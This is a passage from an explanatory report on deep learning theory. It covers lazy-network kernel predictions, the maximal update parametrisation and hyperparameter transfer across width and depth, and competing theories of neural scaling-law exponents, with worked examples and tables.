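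The same network can therefore learn one task from 100 examples and learn almost nothing about another from the same number. For a fully connected network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, smooth patterns have the largest eigenvalues. Bordelon and colleagues show that learning patterns of degree k (products of up to k inputs) takes on the order of d^k examples. The formula can also show that a task is out of reach. One such task is to tell whether the number of switches turned on, out of d, is odd or even. Simon, Dickens and colleagues calculate that when d is odd, the error on this task after D training examples is at least (1 − D/2^(d−1))². With 21 switches, a lazy network of this type needs more than half a million examples to bring the error down to a quarter of its starting value.

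### How well the formula matches experiments

Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks with two layers of weights and up to 10,000 hidden neurons, and on a four-layer network with 500 neurons in each hidden layer. The measured errors lay on the predicted curves. As predicted, the four-layer network began to learn patterns of degree 2 only above about 200 examples, and it learned nothing of a degree-4 target in the range tested. The formula also matched a network trained on subsets of 8,000 MNIST images. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found good agreement for networks of width 500 on artificial tasks and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one of these experiments, the agreement held even at a width of 20.

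These results are impressive because neither team adjusted the formula to fit the measured errors. But they differ from forecasts like Marin's prediction of Delphi's loss, because the formula needs the eigenvalues λ_i and the target's makeup v_i over the whole data distribution. For MNIST, Bordelon and colleagues calculated both from all 8,000 images and their labels, including the images held out for testing. Simon, Dickens and colleagues therefore call such a formula an "omniscient risk estimator". A developer with all that information would already know the answers the network is supposed to learn, so in practice a forecaster would have to estimate both quantities from a sample.

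The calculation also becomes impractical for large datasets, because the kernel table has one entry for each pair of examples. A table for 50,000 images needs 2.5 billion entries, and one for the 628 billion tokens of Delphi's largest run would be too large to compute.

The theory can still explain a trend in networks too complicated for an exact calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed in 2020 that a network stopped after a fixed number of steps has almost the same test error whatever the size of its training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. In kernel regression, stopping early has much the same effect as a larger penalty δ, so early in training κ depends on training time and hardly at all on D. Simon, Dickens and colleagues reproduced the effect in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and showed that kernel regression on a simpler task gives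 curves of the same shape. This supports the explanation, but it isn't a numerical prediction for the ResNet.

### Why real networks need fewer examples

In the lazy limit, a network loses one of the main advantages of deep learning, the ability to discover useful features. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, spread evenly over a sphere, and the target depends only on the square of one of them. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it spreads its learnability equally over all 5,049 patterns of degree 2. It therefore needs about 5,000 examples to learn the target well, even though the target involves just one direction. For a pattern of degree 3, it needs about 170,000.

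A network that can change its features can train its first layer to compute the number that matters, which leaves a much easier problem in one variable, so it doesn't have to cover every direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues review several proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernels to learn targets with this kind of hidden structure. They also cite Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) and Vyas and colleagues (2022) as further evidence that the lazy limit overstates data needs.

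Lee and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their infinite networks, which learn no features, did as well as trained ones or better. The most likely explanation is that fully connected networks find few useful features in small sets of images. A lazy network can also do well if its designers build in the right structure. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyses infinitely wide convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. When the target depends only on small patches, these networks avoid the very rapid growth in data requirements that usually comes with large inputs. The lazy limit is therefore a poor guide mainly when the network has to learn the structure from data.

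It may be a better guide to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further on a new task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear. This makes sense because the model already has useful features, so its parameters need not move far.

### A switch that does not depend on width

Whether a network is lazy depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that a large output scale can make a network lazy at any width. If the output is multiplied by a constant α, training only has to change the unscaled output by 1/α to change the final output by 1. When α is large, small changes to the parameters are enough and the linear approximation holds, but when α is small, the parameters have to move a long way and the features change.

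Simon, Kunin and colleagues repeated the demonstration with two networks of 200 neurons each. Both had to imitate a "teacher" network with three neurons, on inputs of two numbers. Each network's output was α/n times the sum over its neurons, where n is the width. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions, so the network had found the teacher's features. With α = 30, the weights barely moved, yet the loss still fell.

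This experiment also explains why ordinary networks become lazier as they widen. The usual factor of 1/√n equals α/n when α = √n, which is about 14 for 200 neurons and 100 for 10,000. Widening a network in the usual way therefore increases its output scale, α. With a factor of 1/n instead, α stays fixed and the features still change during training, even at infinite width.

### The width at which features stop changing

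Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, measured where this change happens under standard scaling. They trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on small amounts of data from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each width they calculated

β = (kernel size at the lowest test loss − kernel size at the start) / kernel size at the start

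where the size of the kernel is the sum of its eigenvalues. A lazy network has a β of zero. They also tracked the kernel's effective rank, roughly the number of patterns that play a significant part in learning.

In narrow networks, the effective rank rose steadily with width, which Nikolaou and colleagues interpret as a sign of feature learning. It levelled off at a width of about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and in most cases β began to fall at about the same point. After that, β fell roughly as the width to the power −0.8 in three-layer networks and −0.7 in four-layer ones. At ten times the transition width, the relative kernel change would therefore still be 16% to 20% of its value at the transition, so feature learning fades gradually.

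Language models are much wider than this. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the corresponding layers have a width of 14,336 in Mistral-7B and between 18,432 and 73,728 in Google's Gemma models. These models may still not be lazy, because they have a different architecture and train on far more data. In the same study, the kernels of small networks grew faster during training when the dataset was larger, which suggests that more data could move the transition to greater widths. The two signs of the transition also appeared at different widths in the three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, so a single width may not describe it well. The safest conclusion is that widening a network under standard scaling, without adding data, should at some point reduce how many new features it learns.

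### Corrections for finite width

A forecaster can also start from the infinite limit and calculate how a finite network departs from it. Each layer's covariance is an average over n neurons, and Lee and colleagues and *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) both show that the variance of this average shrinks as 1/n. For ReLU neurons without biases, a short calculation shows that the average squared signal in a layer of width n typically varies by a fraction √(5/n) from one random initialization to another, which is 10% at width 500 and 2% at width 10,000.

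These variations build up with depth. In a plain ReLU network with Delphi's dimensions (51 layers and a width of 5,376), one layer adds a variation of 3%, and all 51 together produce about 22%. A deep network must therefore be wider than a shallow one to be equally close to the infinite-width limit. Delphi is not a plain network, so the 22% figure only illustrates this principle and does not estimate Delphi's own variation.

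Roberts and Yaida, working with Hanin, developed this idea into a general method in their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, treating the infinite network as a first approximation and adding corrections that depend on 1/n. A reader of the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* noted in a comment that feature learning then appears as an effect of finite width. The corrected theory can thus describe networks whose features change a little. But the first few corrections are accurate only while they are small, so they poorly describe a network that replaces most of its initial features during training.

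## Can infinite-width theory choose the settings for a large training run?

A developer can use infinite-width theory to work out how the learning rate and the starting weights should change as a model gets wider. If the developer follows these rules, settings tuned on a small model stay close to the best ones for a large model. The developer still has to tune the small model by trial and error, and the rules for width do not cover training length, batch size or weight decay.

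### A limit in which features change

These rules come from the infinite-width limit in which features keep changing during training. A network with one hidden layer of n units reaches this limit when its output is scaled by 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n.

Four teams worked out this limit around 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos. They tracked the distribution of weights across neurons instead of each neuron's weights. A neuron affects the others only through the network's output, and at infinite width that output depends only on the distribution. Training therefore moves the distribution along a deterministic path. Theorists call this approach mean-field theory, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions among many objects with their average effect.

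For a few years the theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Simon and colleagues credit Geiger and colleagues, and Yang and Hu, with extending it to any depth. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu proved that, among all rules that scale each layer's starting weights and learning rate by some power of the width, exactly one makes every layer's updates, and the output layer's starting weights, as large as stability allows. This rule is called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP.

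### From one requirement to a set of rules

The rules of µP follow from one requirement: a training step should change each layer's activations, the numbers its neurons pass on, by an amount that does not depend on width. *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) gives it in compact form:

ΔW · h = Θ(1)

Here h is the list of inputs to a layer, ΔW is the change in its weights, and Θ(1) means that the result neither grows nor shrinks with width.

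In a hidden layer where each neuron adds up n inputs of size about 1, the random terms partly cancel before training, so weights of size 1/√n keep the sum about the same size as n grows. A gradient step moves each weight in a direction that depends on the input it multiplies, so the changes reinforce one another and their sum grows in proportion to n. Each weight can therefore change by only about 1/n per step without making the sum grow with n.

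Most developers of language models use the optimiser Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. With Adam, the learning rate for hidden layers must therefore be proportional to 1/n.

The embedding table needs no such correction. Each token selects one row, so there is no sum over n terms, and the learning rate and starting weights can stay the same as n grows. The output layer adds up n inputs, so its learning rate must also fall as 1/n. Its starting weights must also be about 1/n, smaller than the usual 1/√n. Training shifts the hidden activations in directions that depend on the output weights, so the products of these shifts and the output weights add up without cancelling.

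µP also changes the scaling in attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. Attention multiplies two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adds the products. Transformers normally divide this sum by √d, which is the right scaling when the lists are unrelated. Training makes them related, so µP divides by d instead.

Yang, Hu and colleagues show what goes wrong without these rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Their example is a network with output (V·U)x, where x is a single number and U and V are lists of n weights. Under the standard rules, the entries of U have size 1 and those of V have size 1/√n. After one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the output is

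(V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

where θ depends on the error. The term U·U is about n. If θ is 0.1 and x is 1, a single step changes the output by about 10 at width 100 and by about 1,000 at width 10,000. Under µP, the entries of V have size 1/n, and the learning rates are 1/n for V and n for U. (These differ from the Adam rules because plain gradient descent does not rescale the gradients.) The two middle terms then come to about θ each, so the output changes by about 0.2 at any width.

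Lowering the learning rate for the whole model would also prevent the blow-up, but the embedding of a very wide model would then hardly learn. A wide model under the standard rules can therefore do worse than the same model under µP, even with the best single learning rate.

### Widening a model 16-fold

Suppose a developer tunes a transformer of width 256 with Adam, finds that a learning rate of 0.001 works best, and then wants to train a model of width 4,096. The table compares µP with the usual practice of keeping one learning rate and shrinking the starting weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width.

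| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096, µP | Width 4,096, usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hidden-layer learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Output-layer learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Size of hidden starting weights | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Size of output starting weights | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |

If every input to a hidden neuron is 1 and all the weight changes have the same sign, one training step changes the neuron's total by 256 × 0.001 = 0.26 in the small model. In the large model, the change is 4,096 × 0.0000625 = 0.26 under µP, but 4,096 × 0.001 = 4.1 under the usual practice.

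Theory gives only the ratios between the columns. The value 0.001 comes from tuning the small model, and a different dataset or architecture could need another value.

### Tests of transfer

In the procedure that Yang and colleagues call µTransfer, practitioners set up the large model in µP, tune a small version of it, and copy the tuned settings to the large model. Yang and colleagues first tried this on simple image classifiers. Under the standard rules, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under µP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

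They then moved to larger models. The table reports BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and higher is better. The BLEU scores for transferred settings are medians over repeated searches.

| Large model | Small model tuned | Measure | Transferred settings | Default or published settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | BLEU | 35.33 | 35.40 |
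| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | BLEU | 26.34 | 26.40 |
| BERT-base, 110 million | 13 million | Loss | 1.970 | 1.995 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Loss | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Loss | 1.98 | 2.03 |

Transfer saved compute in the translation tests. With the same compute, the team could try 64 combinations of settings on the 4-million-parameter model or 5 on the full one. Tuning the full model directly gave a median of 35.00 and was less reliable than transfer. The lowest quarter of direct searches ended at 33.62 or below, compared with 35.27 or below for transfer. With the larger translation model, there was only enough compute for three direct tries per search, and training diverged in two of three searches. The default settings that transfer nearly matched presumably came from much more tuning.

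For BERT, an early language model from Google, the search covered 256 combinations and used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. The settings it found were used for both BERT models. For GPT-3, tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining. Copying settings without µP made training diverge in the translation and BERT tests.

The GPT-3 result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. After finishing the experiments, the team discovered that the µP model and the comparison model used different forms of attention. The team also had to train the µP model at higher precision because of numerical problems. Either difference could account for part of the improvement from 2.03 to 1.98.

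Under µP, a wider model should also learn at least as fast as a narrower one with the same settings. Yang and colleagues found that this held at almost every point in training for four-layer models with widths from 256 to 32,768. Developers can make the same comparison early in a run to catch mistakes in the code.

### Adding layers as well as width

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider. Each block of a transformer adds its result to a running list of numbers, so the total can grow with the number of layers, L. To control this, researchers multiply each block's contribution by a power of L:

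h_next = h + L^(−α) F(h)

If the contributions were unrelated, their sum would grow as √L, and α = 0.5 would keep it steady. If they all pointed in the same direction, it would grow as L, and α would have to be 1. In a later paper, from 2023, Yang and other colleagues favoured 0.5 in practice and argued that no value of α allowed true transfer across depth.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Don't be lazy*. They trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and starting weights were stable across these depths only with α = 1. By their analysis, smaller values leave some layers close to lazy, learning only features nearly linear in their own parameters, so the model makes poor use of its depth. They named the α = 1 version CompleteP, which also includes rules for weight decay, normalisation layers and a small constant in Adam.

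For models with 1.9 billion parameters, training with CompleteP took 11.8% less compute than with µP at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34.4% less with 179 layers. Many developers follow Kaplan and colleagues and make models about 100 times as wide as they are deep. With CompleteP, a ratio of about 10 was still close to the best, which suggests that earlier comparisons underrated deep models by training them with poor settings.

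The theory of depth is less settled than the theory of width. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) proved in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that features keep changing in an infinitely deep limit with α = 0.5, but their proof covers only single-layer blocks, which are simpler than a transformer's. The optimiser also affects how much the best learning rate changes with depth. In *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), the best learning rate for Muon, a newer optimiser, barely changed over a 64-fold range of depths, while Adam's shifted by a factor of two.

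### Why a small model is enough

For years the main evidence for transfer was experimental. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof, for deep networks without the non-linear function φ. With φ removed, the output after any number of gradient steps is a polynomial in the learning rate η. After one step, all the terms above the first power of η vanish as the width grows, so the loss becomes a parabola in η with an exact minimum. For one training example whose input numbers have an average square of 1, that minimum is at

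η = 1/L

where L is the number of trained layers. The result makes sense because each layer moves the output by the same amount, so L layers together reach the target with steps of 1/L. It also shows why depth needs its own rule.

After one training step, the best learning rate at width n differs from its infinite-width limit by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. For later steps, Hayou proved that the best learning rate also converges to a value above zero as width grows, provided the limiting loss has a single minimum. Under the standard parametrisation, the one-step optimum instead falls to zero as the network widens. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but in Hayou's experiments the best learning rate also transferred across widths for non-linear networks trained with Adam.

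Transfer from a small model to a large one is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a width where the loss is still improving. If the loss had settled too, there would be no need to train the large model. An infinite-width limit doesn't by itself guarantee that the learning rate settles first, and Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas et al., 2023) measured how closely networks of different widths agree. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves and even made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a simple image task, the agreement lasted throughout training. On ImageNet, a harder image task, and on language modelling, differences grew as training went on. Part of the difference was random variation between runs, which shrinks as width grows.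 Averaging several networks removes this variation, but an average of several narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. The infinite-width limit therefore describes early training well but is a poor basis for forecasting a language model's final loss.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, give a condition for when transferring a learning rate from a small model to a large one saves compute. Let a be the gap between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width, and let b be the gap between the two best learning rates. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so using the small model's value raises the large model's loss by an amount proportional to b². Transfer saves compute in the long run only if b² shrinks faster than a as n grows.

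Suppose a and b both shrink as 1/√n. Making the small model 16 times wider then cuts a to a quarter and the extra loss from copying the learning rate to a sixteenth. Suppose also that the compute for a run grows as n². Ghosh and colleagues' theorem then implies that a hundredfold increase in total compute reduces the gap to the infinite-width loss 3.2-fold with transfer and 2.8-fold with direct tuning. With four settings to tune instead of one, the reduction is still 3.2-fold with transfer but only 2.2-fold with direct tuning.

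µP does not guarantee that the condition holds. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball, a task that needs a very wide network. The best learning rate kept drifting upward with width, and transfer had no advantage over direct tuning. In another artificial task the best learning rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192, so tuning a narrower network would have given the wrong value.

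Transfer worked much better on a small language model. The best learning rate at width 128 was almost exactly right at every width up to 2,048, even though the gap to the infinite-width loss fell to about a quarter of its original size over that range. To find out why, the team divided each step's improvement among different directions in the weight matrices. The 60 most important directions in each matrix produced most of the improvement, and nearly the same amount at every width. Wide networks did better because of the remaining directions, whose contribution depended little on the learning rate near its best value. The best learning rate therefore depended mainly on the top 60 directions, so it barely changed with width.

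Muon is a useful test of this explanation because it makes each update about equally strong in many directions. With Muon, the improvement was less concentrated, and the learning rate from width 128 was noticeably worse for wide models. The evidence is still qualitative, since measuring these rates accurately in realistic models would take too much compute.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) develops a theory of the same effect. It tracks the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. At the start these values form a continuous band, and training pushes a few of them out of it. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, these outliers moved in much the same way at widths from 256 to 2,048. The strongest directions limit how large the learning rate can be before training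 becomes unstable, so the usable learning rate should also stay the same across widths.

For ImageNet and language models, however, training reshaped the whole band instead of producing a few outliers. A simplified model suggests that the edge of the band still converges as networks widen, in which case the explanation would still hold. Lauditi and colleagues say that transfer is not yet fully explained.

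### Settings that need their own rules

Weight decay is the clearest example of a setting that does not transfer to a wider model by itself. In the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. When a hidden layer becomes 16 times wider, µP divides its learning rate by 16, which also makes the decay 16 times weaker. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink a weight to 37% of its size over 10,000 steps. After the widening, it would shrink the weight only to 94%.

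In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), Kosson, Welborn and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The learning rate η transferred well only when they used weight decay that did not depend on η. CompleteP has the same effect because it raises λ in proportion to width. Kosson and colleagues regard this kind of decay as a central cause of successful transfer, so µP's results in long runs may not be due to µP alone.

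Simon and colleagues describe a separate, partial theory of batch size that treats training as a continuous process with random noise. Under this theory, keeping training on nearly the same path when the batch size doubles means doubling the learning rate for plain gradient descent, or multiplying it by √2 for Adam. These rules don't determine which batch size is best.

Yang and colleagues relied only on experiments for training length. Settings usually transferred to longer runs and larger batches once the small model met certain minimums, including a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. But developers who follow a scaling law increase width, depth, batch size and training length together. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) points out that the best learning rate may then no longer follow µP. *Completed Hyperparameter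 Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to all four and applies them to models with 7.2 billion parameters trained on 143 billion tokens.

Instead of using the theory, a developer can find the best learning rate in a series of small runs and fit a curve to the results. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that a straight line on logarithmic axes gave learning rates that were too low for large runs. Fitting along the amount of data worked much better than fitting along model size. The predicted learning rate wasted only about 2% of the training compute compared with the true best one, and finding it took less than 20% of the compute of a full-size search. That can still be a lot, since 20% of a ten-run search is the compute of two full-size runs.

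The two methods can be combined. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) uses µP for small mixture-of-experts models and also maps how their best learning rate changes with the number of parameters and tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, the loss has roughly a single minimum as the learning rate varies, so finding the best rate takes fewer trials.

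A best setting that stays constant as the model widens is not by itself evidence for the theory. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that anyone who has fitted a curve can redefine the setting so that it looks constant. For example, if the best learning rate falls with width n as n^(−0.8), then the best learning rate times n^0.8 is constant. µP is more impressive because its powers of n are calculated before any runs. The same paper finds that training becomes unstable if the embedding's learning rate is too small, which fits the µP rule of leaving that rate unchanged as the model widens.

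### The argument over what µP proves

Simon and colleagues cite µP as evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They admit that the mathematics describes very wide networks and does not fully explain why settings transfer between networks of ordinary width.

In *Quick Paper Review*, Lawrence Chan, who writes about AI safety, wrote that research of this kind had "yielded little practical fruit", with rules like µP as the notable exception. He argued that even those rules could have come from experiments or from rough calculations on simple models. Engineers had also told him that academic theories of this kind were not useful for large language models.

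Chan is right that the rules can be derived in a few lines, by distinguishing sums whose terms cancel from sums whose terms reinforce each other. This is a weak objection to using µP for forecasting, because a developer only needs the rules to be correct. It is a stronger objection to treating µP as evidence for the more elaborate mathematics around it.

A few days later, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of µP as largely the work of one gifted researcher, Greg Yang. When he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier research at Google Brain into how signals pass through random networks. That research already contained special cases of Yang's main theorem. Chan now thinks this tradition has made cumulative progress and testable predictions that experiments have confirmed. He still doubts that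 it can explain why trained networks do well on new data, why particular architectures work, or which features a network will learn.

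## Can theory predict a scaling law before it is measured?

Theory can so far predict scaling laws only in part. Theorists can explain why loss might fall as a power law, and for small language models they have calculated one exponent from the statistics of the text. No theory yet predicts all the exponents and coefficients, along with the loss floor E, for a large model, so developers still have to fit them to small training runs.

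### Where a power law can come from

Suppose a task consists of many separate parts, or modes, and mode k adds an amount proportional to k^−(1+b) to the loss until the model learns it. A mode could be one of a kernel's error patterns, or a single skill. If the model learns the most important modes first and has learned n of them, the remaining loss above the floor is proportional to

Σ k^−(1+b), summed over all k > n, ≈ n^−b / b

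With b = 0.35, each doubling of the number of learned modes reduces the excess loss by about 22% (a factor of 2^−0.35 ≈ 0.78).

Many explanations of scaling laws contain a version of this sum. They differ in what the modes are, what sets b, and how n depends on model size, dataset size and training time.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, derived scaling laws for linear models, which include lazy networks. If the kernel's kth eigenvalue falls as k^−(1+b), the loss falls as D^−b when the dataset size D is the limit and as N^−b when the parameter count N is the limit. They confirmed this on downsized MNIST images, using models in which only the last layer learns and targets built at random from the same features. In this setting, a forecaster can calculate b from the kernel's eigenvalues before any training.

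### The dimension of the data

A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but natural photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suggest that a trained network places its inputs on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and uses its parameters to divide that surface into small cells.

With N cells, each cell has a side length proportional to N^(−1/d). A ReLU network approximates the target with a flat piece in each cell, so its error is proportional to the square of the side length. The loss is the squared error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the side length and falls as N^(−4/d). Doubling N cuts the loss by 29% if d = 8, but by only 7% if d = 40. Bahri and colleagues make a similar argument for the number of training examples, D, based on the distance from a new input to the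 nearest training example, which shrinks as D^(−1/d).

The prediction works well on artificial tasks. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponents closely followed 4/d. Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relationship on standard image datasets. For language models, the measured exponent of 0.076 would require d to be about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90, which gives an exponent of at most 0.044. They regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, since a network can do better if the target has a simple structure, such as a sum of functions that each depend on a few inputs. The language result is compatible with that limit, but 4/d would have been far too low as a forecast.

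The method also needs a trained network, because Sharma and Kaplan estimate d from distances between the network's internal representations of different inputs. A small network may be enough, since the estimate rose by only about 10% across the sizes they tested. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) instead infers the dimension of chemical data from a fitted data exponent of 0.54. With the factor of 4, that exponent gives a dimension of about 7. This inference tests the theory only if someone also measures the dimension independently.

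Other evidence suggests that the inputs affect the scaling exponent more than the labels do. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader groups, the exponent barely changed, but it changed considerably when they added noise to the images.

### Following the whole of training

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses a linear model whose performance can be limited by parameters, data or training time. Its N features are random mixtures of the features of an infinitely wide lazy network. A second exponent, c, joins b and describes the kernel's eigenvalues, which fall as k^−c. Mode k therefore takes time proportional to k^c to learn. After t steps the model has learned about t^(1/c) modes, and the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−b/c).

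Bordelon and colleagues measured both exponents in the initial kernels of image networks that had to tell animate from inanimate objects, and found b = 0.15 and c = 2.0. The table shows what their formulas imply for a lazy network with these values.

| Scarce resource | Exponent | Value here | Increase needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | b | 0.15 | about 100 times |
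| Training examples | b | 0.15 | about 100 times |
| Training steps | b/c | 0.075 | about 10,000 times |
| Compute, divided well | b/(1+c) | 0.05 | about 1 million times |

The predicted compute exponent of 0.05 agreed closely with the curves for linearised networks. Ordinary networks, which learn features, improved faster.

Other teams have added details of real training. According to *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026), Paquette and colleagues (2024) studied a similar model trained on small random batches and found several phases with different scaling behaviour. Kramp and colleagues add weight decay and random noise. In their model, the test error can fall and then rise again, and they relate the best time to stop training to the exponent of the eigenvalues.

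### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that the modes are discrete skills. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) says that, under this proposal, a network learns units of knowledge in order of their contribution to the loss, and the network's size limits how many it can hold. Later papers proved versions of this for artificial tasks, including one made up of many separate parity problems.

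Nguyen and Barbier derive similar behaviour instead of assuming it. In their main example, a teacher network has 200 inputs and 100 features of unequal importance, and they calculate which features any learner could recover from a given amount of noisy data. Features become recoverable one at a time, each suddenly. The k-th most important feature needs data in proportion to k^(1+b) to stand out from the noise, so D examples reveal about D^(1/(1+b)) features. The error falls as D^(−b/(1+b)) until every feature is recoverable, and as 1/D after that. With model size, the error falls as N^−b, where N is now the number of neurons in the learner.

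The derivation agreed with simulations, though it is not a rigorous proof. Networks trained with Adam also followed the predicted data exponents if their width was close to the number of recoverable features. Wider networks did worse because they fitted noise. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) reaches a related result in another minimal model, where many sudden steps add up to a smooth power law if correlations in the data also follow a power law.

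When a language model sees its text only once, the number of training steps grows with the amount of data. In that case, Bordelon and colleagues' model and Nguyen and Barbier's both give a smaller exponent for tokens than for parameters whenever c is greater than 1. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported for Chinchilla's formula, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, fit this pattern, but the refitted exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, do not. The difference between the refitted exponents is too small to refute either theory, but the refit removes most of the support that the original fit provided.

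### Power laws without power-law data

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions, which makes the features interfere with one another. This is called superposition. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) showing that superposition can produce a power law even when the input features don't follow one.

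Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so as a rough estimate, doubling the width m halves the interference. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, and the loss from interference falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to Chinchilla's exponent for parameters, but the match is weak evidence because it was found after the exponent was measured.

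Cagnetta and colleagues also cite Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), who observed power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, again without an explicit power law in the data. Observing a power law therefore does not identify its cause. To choose between theories, researchers have to compare predicted exponents with measured ones.

### Why width and data must grow together

The usual infinite-width calculation keeps the dataset fixed. An infinitely wide network can fit every training example, and its test loss depends on the data but not on the network's size. Simon and colleagues point out that this limit therefore cannot reproduce a scaling law in model size.

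Suppose the excess loss is N^−0.5 + D^−0.5. With D fixed at 10,000, raising N from 10,000 to 100 million lowers the excess only from 0.020 to 0.0101. If D also rises to 100 million, the excess falls to 0.0002.

Corrections for finite width don't predict how scaling differs between tasks, because their exponent is the same for every task. When a network's width is much larger than the number of training examples, the gap between its loss and the infinite-width limit shrinks as 1/width. Bahri and colleagues observed this exponent of 1 across several architectures and image datasets, using about 100 training examples. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) gives the general rule for linear models: the exponent depends on the task for the scarce resource and is 1 for the plentiful one.

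Theorists use joint limits, in which model size and data both go to infinity with some ratio between them fixed. Simon and colleagues think such limits are probably necessary for compute-optimal scaling laws, because Chinchilla's rule increases parameters and tokens in proportion. Bordelon and colleagues' model has a limit of this kind. Early in training, the error from finite model size N shrinks as 1/N for every task, but later it shrinks as N^−b, where b depends on the task. The model also explains why an average of several narrow networks does worse than one wide network, since averaging does not recover modes that none of them learned.

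### How feature learning changes the exponents

Most of these calculations assume fixed features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended their model to networks whose features change. The effect depends on whether the task is hard for the initial kernel, meaning the kernel would need infinitely large weights to represent the target exactly. In the notation above, this happens when b is less than c.

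Feature learning nearly doubles the exponents for training time and compute on hard tasks but leaves them unchanged on easier ones. The team found the same pattern in small networks that learned functions on a circle and in image networks. The animate-or-inanimate task, with b = 0.15 and c = 2.0, is well inside the hard range. If its compute exponent doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, halving the excess loss would take about a thousand times as much compute instead of a million times as much.

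A forecast from the initial kernel can be far too pessimistic, and its error grows with scale because the exponent is wrong. The forecast also leads to the wrong split of compute between model size and training time.

### An exponent calculated from text

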